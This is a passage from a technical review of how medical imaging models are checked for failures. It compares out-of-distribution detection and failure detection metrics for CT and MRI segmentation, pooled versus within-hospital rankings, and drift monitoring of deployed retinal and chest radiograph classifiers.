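| CT, new scanners | 0.50 | 0.18 | 73% |
| CT, COVID-19 patients | 0.50 | 0.00 | 51% |
| CT, liver region | 0.50 | 0.03 | 13% |
| CT, head | 0.50 | 0.21 | 0% |
| MRI, new scanners | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0% |
| MRI, patient motion (simulated) | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0% |

The shift to new MRI scanners was trivial to detect and hardly affected the outlines. The shift to new CT scanners was the hardest in the study to detect, yet the Dice score fell by almost two thirds. Vasiliuk and colleagues acknowledge that their datasets may differ in more ways than the one named, so part of that fall could have another cause, such as a difference in how readers marked the nodules. A damaging shift can also be easy to detect, as it was with the head scans.

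### How EPD changes the rankings

Vasiliuk and colleagues calculated EPD for seven detectors in 11 of these tests, five on CT and six on MRI.

| Detector | CT, OOD AUROC | CT, EPD | MRI, OOD AUROC | MRI, EPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness histograms | 0.89 | 0.16 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| SVD | 0.83 | 0.16 | 0.93 | 0.00 |
| Generalized ODIN | 0.83 | 0.23 | 0.89 | 0.06 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.69 | 0.23 | 0.56 | 0.06 |
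| Ensemble | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.52 | 0.01 |
| MOOD-1 | 0.68 | 0.15 | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| Entropy | 0.66 | 0.29 | 0.47 | −0.01 |
| No detector | | 0.38 | | 0.05 |

MOOD-1 trains a separate network to find artificial anomalies pasted into scans. On CT, it moves from sixth place to first, although it leads the next two detectors by only 0.01. Using any of the detectors on CT is better than using none. On MRI, entropy moves from last to first, and generalized ODIN, which changes the segmentation network's output layer, falls from third place to slightly worse than using no detector.

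The brain scans of patients with glioblastoma, another kind of tumor, help explain the result for entropy. These scans contain no vestibular schwannoma, so the correct outline is empty. The model's Dice scores on them average 0.86 with a standard deviation of 0.34, as expected if it correctly outlined nothing on about 86% of the scans (a score of 1) and wrongly outlined something on the rest (a score of 0). Vasiliuk and colleagues set the entropy score to the value that marks a scan as most familiar whenever the model outlines nothing, so entropy let through 86% of these scans and had an OOD AUROC of 0.14, far worse than chance.

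Entropy failed as a shift detector but was close to perfect at detecting wrong outlines on these scans. Its EPD was −0.07, about the lowest value possible. A detector that accepts exactly the 86% of scans that the model gets right has an EPD of (0.92 − 1) × 0.86, or −0.07. The histogram method detected all 262 glioblastoma scans, for an AUROC of 1.0 and an EPD of 0, but the model had segmented roughly 225 of them correctly.

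Generalized ODIN shows the opposite pattern. It accepted only 21% of the glioblastoma scans, but its EPD was 0.14. Dividing the EPD by the fraction accepted gives an average loss of about 0.67 on those scans, so most of them must have had wrong outlines. The changed output layer may also have made the segmentation worse, which would raise EPD but not affect AUROC.

The result depends on how researchers score scans with nothing to outline. On such a scan, the Dice score falls from 1 to 0 whether the model marks one false spot or 20. Vasiliuk and colleagues therefore also calculated EPD from the number of false spots per CT scan. The ensemble, generalized ODIN and Monte Carlo dropout did best by that measure, while MOOD-1, which led on Dice, was near the bottom. When the researchers retrained the model with more varied, artificially altered images, the retrained model with no detector had the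 best result of all. Adding a detector made the result worse because the detector removed scans on which the retrained model made fewer false spots than the original model made on familiar scans.

Another test used familiar scans damaged by increasing amounts. The mildest damage hardly changed the outlines, so the EPD was close to zero. The OOD AUROC was also lowest for these scans (0.5 to 0.6), which on its own might suggest that researchers need better detectors for subtle shifts.

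### Testing failure detection directly

Zenk and colleagues go further and drop the outlier label. When a hospital starts to use a model trained elsewhere, all of the hospital's scans are technically out-of-distribution, but only some of the model's outlines will be bad.

They set four requirements for a fair test. Three adapt those of Jaeger and colleagues to segmentation: the test should measure failure detection itself with a metric that suits any confidence score, judge the model and the score together, and use realistic failures, such as those caused by new scanners or patient groups. The fourth is that the test should allow any definition of risk, including a continuous one. A score only has to give better outlines higher confidence, not predict their Dice values.

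Earlier studies added deliberately corrupted outlines to the test set, which provided a wide range of quality. A test that requires realistic failures cannot include these outlines, because some of their errors might never occur in practice. The segmentation model also did not produce them, so a score that depends on the model's internal features or on disagreement within an ensemble cannot evaluate them.

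AURC, with 1 minus the Dice score as the risk, meets the other three requirements. Researchers often use a rank correlation between confidence and Dice instead, but it doesn't reflect the size of the errors. Zenk and colleagues give an example with four outlines whose risks are 0.1, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.72. Swapping the last two in a perfect ranking lowers the rank correlation as much as swapping the first two. But 0.7 and 0.72 are almost equal, so swapping the last two raises the AURC by less than 0.002, while swapping the first two raises it by 0.1.

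That is a ratio of 60 to 1, although the gap in risk between the first two outlines is only 20 times the gap between the last two. The remaining factor of three comes from the extra weight AURC puts on the most confident cases. Traub and colleagues object to this weighting, and their AUGRC would give a ratio of exactly 20 to 1.

### The datasets and the scores

The benchmark uses six datasets.

| Structure to outline | Type of scan | Training scans | What differs in the test scans |
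|---|---|---|---|
| Brain tumor | MRI | 235 | More low-grade tumors |
| Brain tumor, single small slices | MRI | 939 | Artificial corruptions |
| Heart chambers and muscle | MRI | 190 | Scanners from three other manufacturers |
| Prostate | MRI | 26 | Other institutions |
| COVID-19 lung lesions | CT | 160 | Other institutions |
| Kidney, cysts and tumors | CT | 367 | Nothing |

The test sets with a shift also include familiar scans. For the kidney data, Zenk and colleagues added no shift because the familiar test scans already produced enough bad outlines.

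Some confidence scores start with the model's uncertainty at each voxel, measured by entropy, and combine the values into one number for the scan. The simplest method averages them, but this penalizes large structures because models are usually least certain along a structure's border. If a round tumor's diameter doubles, its border has four times the area, so the average uncertainty over the whole scan can rise about fourfold even if the outline is just as accurate. Zenk and colleagues also tried leaving out the border, using only the most uncertain block of the scan, and training a random forest (a collection of decision trees) to predict the Dice score from features of the uncertainty map.

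Other scores apply to the whole scan. Quality regression trains a second network to predict the Dice score from a scan and its outline. The Mahalanobis detector uses the segmentation network's features. A variational autoencoder, a network trained to compress and rebuild correct outlines, gives low confidence to an outline with an unusual shape.

### Pairwise Dice

Pairwise Dice, the best confidence score in the benchmark, is also one of the simplest. Five networks, trained from different random starting points, each outline the structure. The Dice formula usually compares a prediction with a reference outline, but here it compares each pair of the networks' outlines, and the average over all pairs is the confidence score. M outlines form M(M − 1)/2 pairs, so five networks give ten.

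Suppose four of five networks outline a tumor similarly, with a Dice score of 0.9 for each pair, while the fifth includes a large piece of healthy tissue and scores 0.5 against each of the others. Six pairs score 0.9 and four score 0.5, so the average pairwise Dice is 0.74. Unlike average entropy, pairwise Dice measures disagreement relative to the size of the structure.

Pairwise Dice doesn't require a reference outline, so a hospital can calculate it for every new patient. The hospital can also use repeated runs of one network with Monte Carlo dropout instead of training five networks. Zenk and colleagues took the idea of pairwise Dice from earlier work on brain segmentation that used dropout.

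| AURC × 100 (lower is better) | Brain tumor | Heart | Prostate | COVID-19 | Kidney |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network, average entropy | 20.1 | 14.8 | 27.3 | 36.5 | 16.1 |
| Single network, Mahalanobis | 15.3 | 15.0 | 33.7 | 28.5 | 15.1 |
| Single network, quality regression | 11.5 | 13.4 | 31.9 | 30.5 | 9.8 |
| Ensemble, average entropy | 16.6 | 13.8 | 23.4 | 33.1 | 14.3 |
| Monte Carlo dropout, pairwise Dice | 11.3 | 12.8 | 24.8 | 25.1 | 8.9 |
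| Ensemble, pairwise Dice | 10.5 | 11.8 | 23.0 | 24.0 | 8.4 |

Pairwise Dice with an ensemble had the lowest AURC of the 22 combinations of network and score on every dataset, including the small brain slices. On the COVID-19 scans, its AURC was 12.5 points lower than the simplest baseline's. Averaged over all coverage levels, the Dice score of the accepted outlines was therefore 0.76 instead of 0.635.

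An ensemble also produces better outlines, so part of the gain doesn't come from better confidence scores. The two ensemble rows use the same outlines and differ only in the score, so comparing them isolates the score's effect. On the kidney scans, changing the score lowered the AURC from 14.3 to 8.4, so most of the improvement came from better ranking. On the prostate scans, the same change lowered the AURC only from 23.4 to 23.0, and nearly all of the gain over a single network with average entropy came from switching to an ensemble.

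Quality regression often ranked third, behind the two versions of pairwise Dice, but it did poorly on the prostate and COVID-19 scans. The prostate dataset has only 26 training scans, which are probably too few for a second network to learn what a bad outline looks like. Both datasets also have a strong distribution shift. Zenk and colleagues used a plain version of the method, without balancing good and bad outlines in its training data, so a more careful version might do better.

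The Mahalanobis detector had a better (lower) AURC than average entropy on the same single network for four of the six datasets, but quality regression beat it on five. When Zenk and colleagues evaluated the same scores by OOD AUROC, the Mahalanobis detector ranked first on most datasets. The classification experiments with rulers and ultrasound scanners showed the same reversal, but here it occurs with 3D scans and a graded risk.

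Replacing the Dice score with a measure of the distance between the predicted and reference borders changed the ranking little, except on the COVID-19 data, where the Mahalanobis detector came first in some repetitions. That detector was also especially good at detecting shift on that dataset, so an image's unfamiliarity may have predicted border errors better than overlap errors there.

Pairwise Dice can only detect errors on which the networks disagree, and networks trained on the same scans can make the same mistake. In one kidney scan, all five networks outlined masses outside the kidneys, and they agreed so closely that the score would have missed the error. The score worked better on prostate scans in which a coil inside the patient's rectum changed the image's appearance. The training data contained no such coils, and the networks produced badly wrong outlines but often disagreed with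 one another.

Pairwise Dice also does not estimate the true Dice score. On one COVID-19 scan the two values differed a lot, perhaps because readers at that institution had marked lesions differently. AURC doesn't penalize this mismatch, but a hospital would need to check a rule such as "accept above 0.8" against its own outlines before using it.

### Where the two gradings disagree

Both EPD and AURC require reference outlines for the test scans, or at least knowledge that there is nothing to outline. EPD also needs an outlier label for every scan, because it averages over unfamiliar scans and takes its threshold and baseline from familiar ones. Vasiliuk and colleagues nevertheless present it as avoiding an explicit distinction between familiar and unfamiliar data. Because the average covers only unfamiliar scans, EPD cannot measure failures on familiar data, as Zenk and colleagues object.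 It could not be calculated for the kidney dataset, which has no unfamiliar scans.

This can hide a difference, as a hypothetical test set of 100 familiar and 20 unfamiliar scans shows. The model outlines 90 of the familiar scans well (Dice 0.90) and 10 badly (0.30), for an average of 0.84. Of the unfamiliar scans, 10 have a Dice score of 0.84 and 10 have a score of 0.44. Each safeguard may flag five familiar scans.

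| Safeguard | Unfamiliar scans flagged | Familiar scans flagged | EPD | Outlines accepted | Average risk of accepted outlines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect shift detector | All 20 | 5 at random | 0 | 95 | 0.160 |
| Good failure detector | The 10 bad ones | 5 bad ones | 0 | 105 | 0.134 |

The failure detector accepts more outlines, and they are better on average, but the two have the same EPD.

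AURC is insensitive to a different problem, a rare but disastrous shift. Suppose 10 of 1,000 scans show the wrong body part and get a Dice score of 0. Removing all 10 lowers the average risk by less than 0.01, so AURC will barely distinguish a safeguard that catches them from one that accepts them with average confidence. EPD, calculated on those 10 scans alone, would be 0 for the safeguard that catches them and equal to the full Dice score on familiar scans for the one that accepts them. EPD is therefore more useful to a developer who wants to know what happens when someone sends a head scan to a lung model.

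EPD also describes performance at a single threshold, as a hospital would use, while AURC averages over many thresholds that no hospital would choose. Zenk and colleagues suggest comparing safeguards at a chosen operating point instead if the application has a clear target, such as an average Dice score of at least 0.9 among accepted outlines. Their AURC values also depend on the mix of test scans, because the ranking pools cases from several hospitals.

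Both metrics include the effect of any change to the segmentation model, so a fair comparison of confidence scores requires a fixed model.

The two studies' results on entropy probably differ more because of the tasks than the metrics. Entropy had the best EPD on MRI, where some of the unfamiliar scans contained no target tumor and an empty outline was correct. It had the worst EPD of the seven detectors on CT, where most unfamiliar scans received wrong outlines. Zenk and colleagues generally tested scans that contained the target structure, and average entropy on a single network did poorly on those too.

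### A later detector for lung tumors

Neither proposal has become a universal standard. In *Tumor-anchored deep feature random forests for out-of-distribution detection in lung cancer segmentation*, Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan (2025) grade their detector, RF-Deep, by the outliers it finds. They criticize many existing detectors as too sensitive because they flag any deviation from the training data. RF-Deep is meant to ignore ordinary differences between scanners and catch scans of patients with other diseases or of other body parts.

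RF-Deep starts from the segmentation model's outline. It crops four blocks around the predicted tumor regions in each scan and extracts the network's features from each block. A random forest, trained on lung cancer scans and known outliers, gives each block a probability of being an outlier, and RF-Deep averages these probabilities.

Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan tested their forest-based detector on 140 scans of lung cancer patients and 1,916 other CT scans. Its AUROC for detecting out-of-distribution (OOD) scans was 0.958 for scans showing blood clots in the lungs and 0.933 for chest scans of patients who had tested negative for COVID-19. The AUROC rounded to 1.00 for kidney cancer scans and healthy abdominal scans. A Mahalanobis detector using the same features reached 0.873 and 0.845 on the two chest datasets. When Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan withheld each type of outlier from the forest's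 training, its AUROC on the chest datasets fell to 0.912 and 0.910.

The RF-Deep paper reports Dice scores only for the lung cancer scans and doesn't report selective risk or EPD. In this test, the outlier label is still a fairly good substitute for the failure label, because any tumor outline on a scan without a lung tumor is wrong, and the model drew at least one on almost 90% of the unfamiliar scans. At 95% sensitivity, RF-Deep mistook 15.2% of the blood-clot scans for familiar ones, so at most about 15% of them would pass with a false tumor outline.

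The two labels differ on the remaining 10% or so, where the model outlined nothing. Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan suggest treating the missing outline as a sign that the scan is an outlier. That would improve outlier detection but also flag scans the model got right. Vasiliuk and colleagues had argued in their companion study that rejecting a correct empty outline should count as a mistake.

The AUROC also doesn't measure whether RF-Deep detects bad outlines in the kind of patients the model was built for. Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan don't test whether RF-Deep gives the 140 lung cancer scans worse scores when their outlines are worse. The forest could score a scan as in-distribution even if the model outlines the lung tumor at half its true size.

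## Ranking hospitals instead of patients: a 2026 segmentation study

Zenk and colleagues dropped the outlier label from their benchmark, but they ranked the scans from all of a dataset's hospitals together. *Foundation Model and Radiomics Distance Scores for Post-Hoc Segmentation Failure Detection* (Joham, Guglielmo and colleagues, 2026) found that a pooled ranking can still favor a shift detector. If a model does well at one hospital and badly at another, a score can perform well by separating the two hospitals' scans, even if it doesn't separate good outlines from bad ones at the second hospital.

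### One training site and several test sites

Joham and colleagues had in mind a hospital that uses a segmentation model through an online service. The hospital receives the outlines but cannot inspect the model, so its safeguard can use only each scan and its outline.

The study trained nnU-Net, a widely used segmentation method that adapts its settings to each dataset, on prostate MRI from one site. Each outline came from a vote among five networks. The average Dice score was 0.93 on scans from the training site, but scores varied widely across the 86 scans from five other sites.

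| Test site | Scans | Coil in the rectum | Magnet strength (tesla) | Mean Dice | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HK | 12 | Yes | 1.5 | 0.89 | 0.03 |
| UCL | 13 | No | 1.5 to 3 | 0.86 | 0.04 |
| I2CVB | 19 | No | 3 | 0.68 | 0.16 |
| BMC | 30 | Yes | 1.5 | 0.63 | 0.22 |
| BIDMC | 12 | Yes | 3 | 0.18 | 0.19 |

The training scans came from a 3-tesla magnet with a surface coil. HK and BMC both differed from this setup in the same two ways, yet the model did nearly as well at HK as at the training site and much worse at BMC. No one could have predicted from the scanner settings alone which site would be harder for the model.

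A second model outlined the hippocampus, a brain structure involved in memory. Joham and colleagues trained it on healthy people and tested it on 320 hippocampi from two other datasets, which included patients with schizophrenia and Alzheimer's disease.

### Distances that depend on the outline

In the experiments with rulers and fetal scans, the scores that were best at detecting shift measured how unusual an image was, regardless of the classifier's output. Joham and colleagues also use the Mahalanobis distance, but they include the predicted outline in the features, so the same scan gets a different score if its outline changes. They compute the mean and covariance from the training scans with their correct outlines. A large distance therefore means the new case does not resemble the correctly outlined training scans.

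Joham and colleagues compute their shape score from the predicted outline alone, without the image. They start with 14 measurements, such as the outline's maximum diameter, its flatness and how close it is to a sphere. They then discard measurements that hardly vary, have too many extreme values or nearly duplicate another one, which leaves six for the prostate and 11 for the hippocampus. A prostate outline with a long spike would get a large distance, but a well-shaped outline in the wrong place might not.

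The other score uses DINOv3, a general-purpose foundation model that Joham and colleagues leave unchanged:

1. Take each slice of the scan in which the outline covers more than 10 pixels, and tint the outlined area orange.
2. Run the slice through DINOv3, which converts each small patch of it into a list of features.
3. Average the patches, giving each a weight equal to the share of it that the outline covers. Patches outside the outline count for nothing.
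4. Average the slices, giving more weight to those with a larger outlined area.
5. Scale the resulting features to a fixed length and compute the Mahalanobis distance.

The scaling in the last step comes from *Mahalanobis++* (2025), which found that the ordinary distance depends heavily on the overall size of the features and can miss outliers whose features are small.

For comparison, Joham and colleagues tested a whole-image version. It leaves out the orange tint, replaces the weighted patches with DINOv3's summary of the entire slice, and uses the outline only to choose and weight the slices.

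The two strongest baselines were pairwise Dice, computed from the five networks' outlines, and Atlas-RCA. Atlas-RCA builds on a 2017 method. *Reverse Classification Accuracy* proposed training a new model on a predicted outline as if it were correct, then testing that model on scans with known outlines. If the prediction was good, the new model should work on at least some of them. Atlas-RCA replaces the new model with image registration, which stretches one scan to match another. It aligns the new scan with every reference scan, carries the predicted outline across and uses the best Dice score against the known outlines as the confidence score. Registration can fail without warning, and pairwise Dice requires outlines from several networks, which an online service may not provide.

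### What changed when each site had its own ranking

Joham and colleagues calculated excess AURC in two ways, using one minus the Dice score as the risk. The pooled figure comes from a single ranking of all the test scans. For the within-site figure, they ranked each site's scans separately and averaged the results, giving every site equal weight.

| Excess AURC × 100 (lower is better) | Prostate, pooled | Prostate, within sites | Hippocampus, pooled | Hippocampus, within sites |
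|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3, whole image | 6.6 | 7.3 | 3.9 | 2.9 |
| DINOv3, whole image with orange tint | 6.3 | 7.7 | 3.5 | 2.7 |
| DINOv3, weighted patches | 5.0 | 4.0 | 2.9 | 2.4 |
| DINOv3, weighted patches with orange tint | 3.8 | 3.0 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Shape of the outline | 1.4 | 2.8 | 2.9 | 2.6 |

On the prostate scans, the whole-image score did better with the sites pooled than within individual sites, and tying the features to the outline reversed this. Another whole-image score, which measures a plain distance between summaries of brightness and texture, also did better pooled (5.5) than within sites (7.5). Joham and colleagues attribute these results to the differences between sites. A score that separates BIDMC's scans from HK's does well in the pooled test even if it ranks scans poorly within each site.

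The raw figures probably understate the problem, because the pooled test includes larger differences in risk, so a random ranking does worse on it. Judging roughly from the sites' means and standard deviations, a random ranking would score around 20 on the pooled test and around 10 within sites. On that estimate, the whole-image score would remove about two thirds of the avoidable excess on the pooled test but only about a quarter within sites, while the best DINOv3 version would remove about 80% and 70%.

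Most of a pooled ranking also concerns which site's scans come first, because 78% of all possible pairs of prostate scans contain scans from two different sites.

The hippocampus data are weak in a different way, because one dataset supplies 270 of the 320 cases and the other supplies only 50. Only about 2% of the possible pairs consist of two cases from the smaller dataset, so the order of those 50 cases among themselves could change almost completely without much effect on a score's pooled result.

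Pooling also changed which of the two proposed scores seemed better. The shape score was clearly ahead on the pooled prostate scans (1.4 against 3.8), and the best DINOv3 score was ahead on the pooled hippocampi (2.2 against 2.9). Within sites, neither score was clearly better for either organ. Joham and colleagues warn against concluding from the pooled results that shape is the better signal when scanners change and image features are better when patients change.

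Atlas-RCA had the best within-site average across the two organs. It led both proposed scores by less than 0.8 on each organ, and all four differences were compatible with zero. Pairwise Dice also ranked near the top and beat the shape score by 1.1 on the hippocampi. The success of pairwise Dice in the benchmark by Zenk and colleagues is therefore unlikely to have come only from differences between sites.

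The choice of foundation model mattered less than the use of the outline. Joham and colleagues repeated the tests with one model trained further on radiology images and another trained on 3D CT and MRI scans. Neither consistently outperformed DINOv3 within sites, but focusing on the outlined area improved results with all three.

### Six patients at two hospitals

A hypothetical example shows how much the pooled and within-site results can differ. Hospital A has three scans with risks of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15, and hospital B has three with risks of 0.40, 0.60 and 0.80. A perfect ranking accepts the scans in that order. As coverage rises, the average risk among the accepted scans is 0.05, 0.075, 0.10, 0.175, 0.26 and 0.35, which gives an AURC of 0.168.

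Now suppose a score ranks all of A's scans ahead of B's but reverses the correct order within each hospital. In order of acceptance, the scans' risks are 0.15, 0.10, 0.05, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.40. The score's AURC is 0.223, so its excess AURC is 0.055.

| Ranking | Risks, from most to least confident | Pooled excess AURC | Mean within-site excess AURC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.40, 0.60, 0.80 | 0 | 0 |
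| Right hospital, patients reversed | 0.15, 0.10, 0.05, 0.80, 0.60, 0.40 | 0.055 | 0.125 |
| Right order of patients, hospitals alternating | 0.05, 0.40, 0.10, 0.60, 0.15, 0.80 | 0.058 | 0 |
| Random (expected value) | | 0.182 | 0.063 |
| Worst possible | 0.80, 0.60, 0.40, 0.15, 0.10, 0.05 | 0.390 | 0.125 |

The score ranks patients as badly as possible within each hospital, yet its pooled AURC is 0.055, well below the 0.182 of a random ranking and the 0.390 of the worst possible one. It also narrowly beats a score that ranks patients perfectly within each hospital but doesn't account for B's scans being harder. Replacing AURC with AUGRC would not solve this, because both scores would have an AUGRC of 0.156.

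The difference matters if hospital B can review only one of its three scans. With the reversed score, a radiologist checks the scan with the best outline, and the hospital accepts the other two, which have an average risk of 0.70. The expected average would be 0.60 if the hospital chose the scan to review at random, and the average would be 0.50 if the score ranked the patients correctly.

A benchmark can therefore use the failure label, or a graded risk like this one, and still reward distribution-shift detection. This can happen whenever the model's error rate differs between hospitals and the images show which hospital they came from. A shift detector benefits only if the unfamiliar hospitals are also the difficult ones. In the pooled prostate test by Zenk and colleagues, the Mahalanobis detector did worse than average entropy.

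### An old problem in medical statistics

Researchers had already found the same effect in diagnosis. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) combined chest radiographs from the NIH, where 1.2% were positive for pneumonia, with radiographs from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where 34.2% were. Ranking the combined test set by hospital alone gave an AUROC of 0.861. A network trained on images from both hospitals reached 0.931 on the combined set but only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images and 0.733 on the NIH images. Another network could identify the hospital from the radiograph more than 99.9% of the time, so the images contained the information needed for this shortcut.

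Statisticians have a general argument for separating the two kinds of comparison. In *Assessing discriminative ability of risk models in clustered data*, van Klaveren, Steyerberg and colleagues (2014) studied models that predict which patients will die after a head injury. They argued that ranking patients correctly within a hospital matters most, because a hospital deciding whom to treat chooses among its own patients. The same reasoning favors the within-site figure for a safeguard that selects scans for a hospital's own radiologists.

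Averaging the hospitals' results still requires a choice of weights. In a study of 35 European centers, the average probability of ranking a pair correctly was 0.75 with equal weights and 0.84 when more precise estimates counted for more. Weighting by number of patients let one center with 494 of the 2,081 patients dominate. The study's recommended method, a random-effects average that allows for real differences between centers, gave 0.77, but the predicted range for a new center was 0.60 to 0.95. Joham and colleagues use equal weights for each organ, which prevents a large site from dominating but gives a prostate site with 12 scans as much influence as one with 30, and the hippocampus dataset with 50 cases as much as the one with 270.

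### Why Joham and colleagues keep the pooled figure

Joham and colleagues recommend reporting both figures, because some users do choose among patients from different hospitals. For example, a central team might receive outlines from several hospitals and have time to correct only a few. The team would be sensible to spend most of its effort on BIDMC, and a pooled ranking gives a score credit for directing it there. But the team could achieve much of this without a score, because manually checking a small sample of outlines from each site would show that BIDMC's were mostly unusable.

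The pooled figure also shows whether one threshold can work at every hospital. In the example, the score that ranks each hospital's patients perfectly places B's best scan (risk 0.40) ahead of two much better scans from A, so it would need a different threshold at each hospital. *MIRTO* (2026) describes a similar problem in brain MRI, where a score can rank the voxels correctly within every patient but do poorly on the pooled voxels because its scale varies between patients.

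### Small sites and wide intervals

The within-site results are less precise than they look in the table. For prostate scans, the 95% confidence interval is 3.9 to 9.8 for the whole-image score and 1.5 to 4.2 for the best DINOv3 version. The interval for the difference between that version and the shape score is −1.93 to 1.52, so two scores described as "indistinguishable" could still differ substantially in either direction. Two of the five sites have only 12 scans. The outlines at HK and UCL were also nearly all good, so there were few failures to find, and the average depends mostly on the other three sites.

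This is a general difficulty with within-site evaluation. Van Klaveren, Steyerberg and colleagues (2019) caution in *The calibrated model-based concordance improved assessment of discriminative ability in patient clusters* that estimates of ranking ability can be too extreme in small groups. *Transcriptome-informed multi-modal AI for predicting neoadjuvant therapy response from breast cancer biopsies* (2026) also avoids ranking patients from different cohorts together, and it leaves out any cohort with fewer than 30 pairs of one positive and one negative case.

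The study covers only two organs, with one training site and one segmentation model for each. Both organs have a fairly predictable shape, which helps the shape score. Tumors and other lesions vary much more, and Joham and colleagues expect image features to matter more for them. They also used the model's own training scans as the reference for their distances. A hospital that buys a model may not have those scans or statistics computed from them, and the researchers did not test whether another set of well-outlined scans would work as well.

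Some test sets have too few patients per site to rank patients within a site. Bennett, Woodland and colleagues (2026), in *A Real-World Evaluation of Failure Detection for Liver CT Segmentation*, tested safeguards for a liver model already in use. Their test set had 400 patients from their own institution and 100 from nearly 70 outside sites, an average of fewer than two per outside site. The outside data cover many scanners and protocols, but they cannot show how well a score would rank patients within any one of those hospitals.

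## Monitoring a deployed model: drift alarms and drops in accuracy

A hospital that uses a model rarely has the labels that researchers use to test safeguards. Reference diagnoses may arrive weeks or months later, and for many patients nobody ever checks the model's answer. The hospital does have every new image, so many monitoring methods compare a recent batch of images with a batch from before deployment and raise an alarm if the two differ.

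A batch of images can differ from the validation data even if no single image looks unusual. Suppose a developer validates a retinal screening model on patients from many clinics, and a new customer uses it mainly on patients with cataracts. Each new photograph resembles some of the validation photographs, so a detector that examines one image at a time finds no outliers. Only the mix of patients has changed, which researchers call a subgroup shift.

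### A two-sample test, step by step

A two-sample test asks whether two groups of images could have come from the same distribution. Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024), in *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, compared three such tests. The best one works as follows:

1. Collect images from the validation data and from clinical use, and split each group into a training part and a test part.
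2. Train a network on the two training parts to recognize which group an image came from. This requires no diagnoses.
3. Run the network on the two test parts, average its raw output for each group and calculate the difference between the averages.
4. Pool the test images, divide them at random into two new groups and calculate the difference again. Repeat this many times.
5. Raise an alarm if a difference as large as the real one occurs in fewer than 5% of the random divisions.

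If both groups come from the same distribution, the network can only guess which group a new image belongs to, and the real difference should be similar to the differences from random divisions. If 3 of 999 random divisions give a difference at least as large as the real one, the p-value is (1 + 3)/(1 + 999), or 0.004, and the test raises an alarm.

At the 5% threshold, about one test in 20 raises an alarm when nothing has changed. A hospital that ran an independent test every week would have a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* (2022) recommends control charts, which plot a summary number over time and mark its normal range. A wider range produces fewer false alarms but delays detection of real changes.

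The p-value measures how strong the evidence for a difference is, not how large the difference is. Suppose the network's average output differs between the groups by only 0.05 standard deviations. A standard test would detect this about 12% of the time with 500 test images per group, and about 94% of the time with 10,000. The difference is the same size in both cases, and it may not affect a single diagnosis. Two real groups of patients are almost never exactly alike, so a hospital that collects enough images will eventually get an alarm.

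### Simulated shifts in retinal photographs

Koch and colleagues used 130,486 retinal photographs from 31,805 patients in California. They trained a classifier to grade diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes, from 0 (healthy) to 4. They then simulated shifts by filling the new batch with one type of patient or image, and measured how often each test detected the change.

They also reported the classifier's performance for each subgroup, so readers can compare how easy a shift was to detect with how it would affect the classifier. In the table, sensitivity is the share of patients needing a referral (grade 2 or above) that the classifier found. Detection rates are for the test described above with 500 test images per group.

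| New batch contains only | Training images per group | Detection rate | Accuracy over five grades | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original mix | | | 0.87 | 0.66 |
| Images of merely adequate quality | 500 | 100% | 0.84 | 0.66 |
| Patients with other conditions, such as cataract | 500 | 100% | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| White patients | 100 | 100% | 0.90 | 0.54 |
| Asian patients | 500 | 100% | 0.90 | 0.60 |
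| Patients of African descent | 500 | 100% | 0.83 | 0.63 |
| Latin American patients | 2,000 | Nearly 100% | 0.87 | 0.66 |
| Women | 30,000 | 79% | 0.88 | 0.66 |

The shift to women was detectable but hardly mattered. With enough images, the network could tell a patient's sex from a retinal photograph, which human experts cannot do, but the classifier performed almost equally well on women and men.

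In this table, the two shifts that changed performance least were also the hardest to detect. This is partly because women made up 60% of the original data and Latin American patients 70%. A batch from a majority group resembles the original mix, and the classifier's overall accuracy is close to its accuracy on that group. A hospital can't rely on this pattern, because the test detected the shift to Asian patients every time even though accuracy was higher for them.

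Whether a shift is harmful can also depend on the measure. For Asian and White patients, accuracy rose while sensitivity fell. Sensitivity among White patients fell from 0.66 to 0.54, so the classifier would miss almost half of those who needed a referral. For patients with other conditions, accuracy fell while sensitivity rose. The alarm doesn't show which measure changed or in which direction.

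All three tests easily detected a batch of photographs whose quality was too poor for a doctor to interpret them. Two of the tests could do so with about 100 training images and 50 test images from each group. Koch and colleagues could not measure the classifier's accuracy on these photographs, but using it on them would clearly be unsafe.

The classifier was only a demonstration, and its sensitivity was too low for clinical use. The shifts were also extreme, since a real clinic rarely changes from a mixed population to a single group. When Koch and colleagues instead increased the share of low-quality images by varying amounts, smaller increases were harder to detect.

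### Chest radiographs before and during COVID-19

Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, studied real data drift using 239,235 chest radiographs taken between 2016 and 2020 at a hospital system in Mississauga, Canada. They had adapted a classifier for 14 findings to the hospital system using 10,000 radiographs from 2016.

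The study compared three drift detectors. The first used 512 features from a network trained to compress and rebuild radiographs, the second used the classifier's 14 outputs, and the third used both. Each detector compared 500 earlier images with 500 later ones, usually drawn from 30-day periods with a 30-day gap between them.

The combined detector raised an alarm when COVID-19 arrived and another when the first wave ended, though with a delay. The classifier's AUROC, averaged over the findings, hardly changed. Kore and colleagues conclude that tracking performance is a poor way to detect drift. The result also means that a drift alarm is poor evidence of a drop in performance.

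However, a stable AUROC is weak evidence that the pandemic did no harm. The classifier had no label for COVID-19, so missed cases did not count as errors in the average. A program had also extracted the reference labels from radiologists' reports, and changes in how radiologists wrote during the pandemic could have affected the extraction. AUROC also can't reveal a badly placed cut-off, the main problem with edema cases at Stanford in the study by Chapagai and colleagues.

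Kore and colleagues also created artificial drifts by replacing part of a batch of 4,000 images with images from one group of patients. The combined detector raised an alarm when they replaced 5% of the batch with images from patients aged 18 to 35, but they had to replace 30% when the patients were over 65. They could not explain the difference. AUROC was stable in most of these tests. When they added more patients from one hospital site, all the averaged performance measures changed by less than 3%. Scores for individual findings changed more but were noisy.

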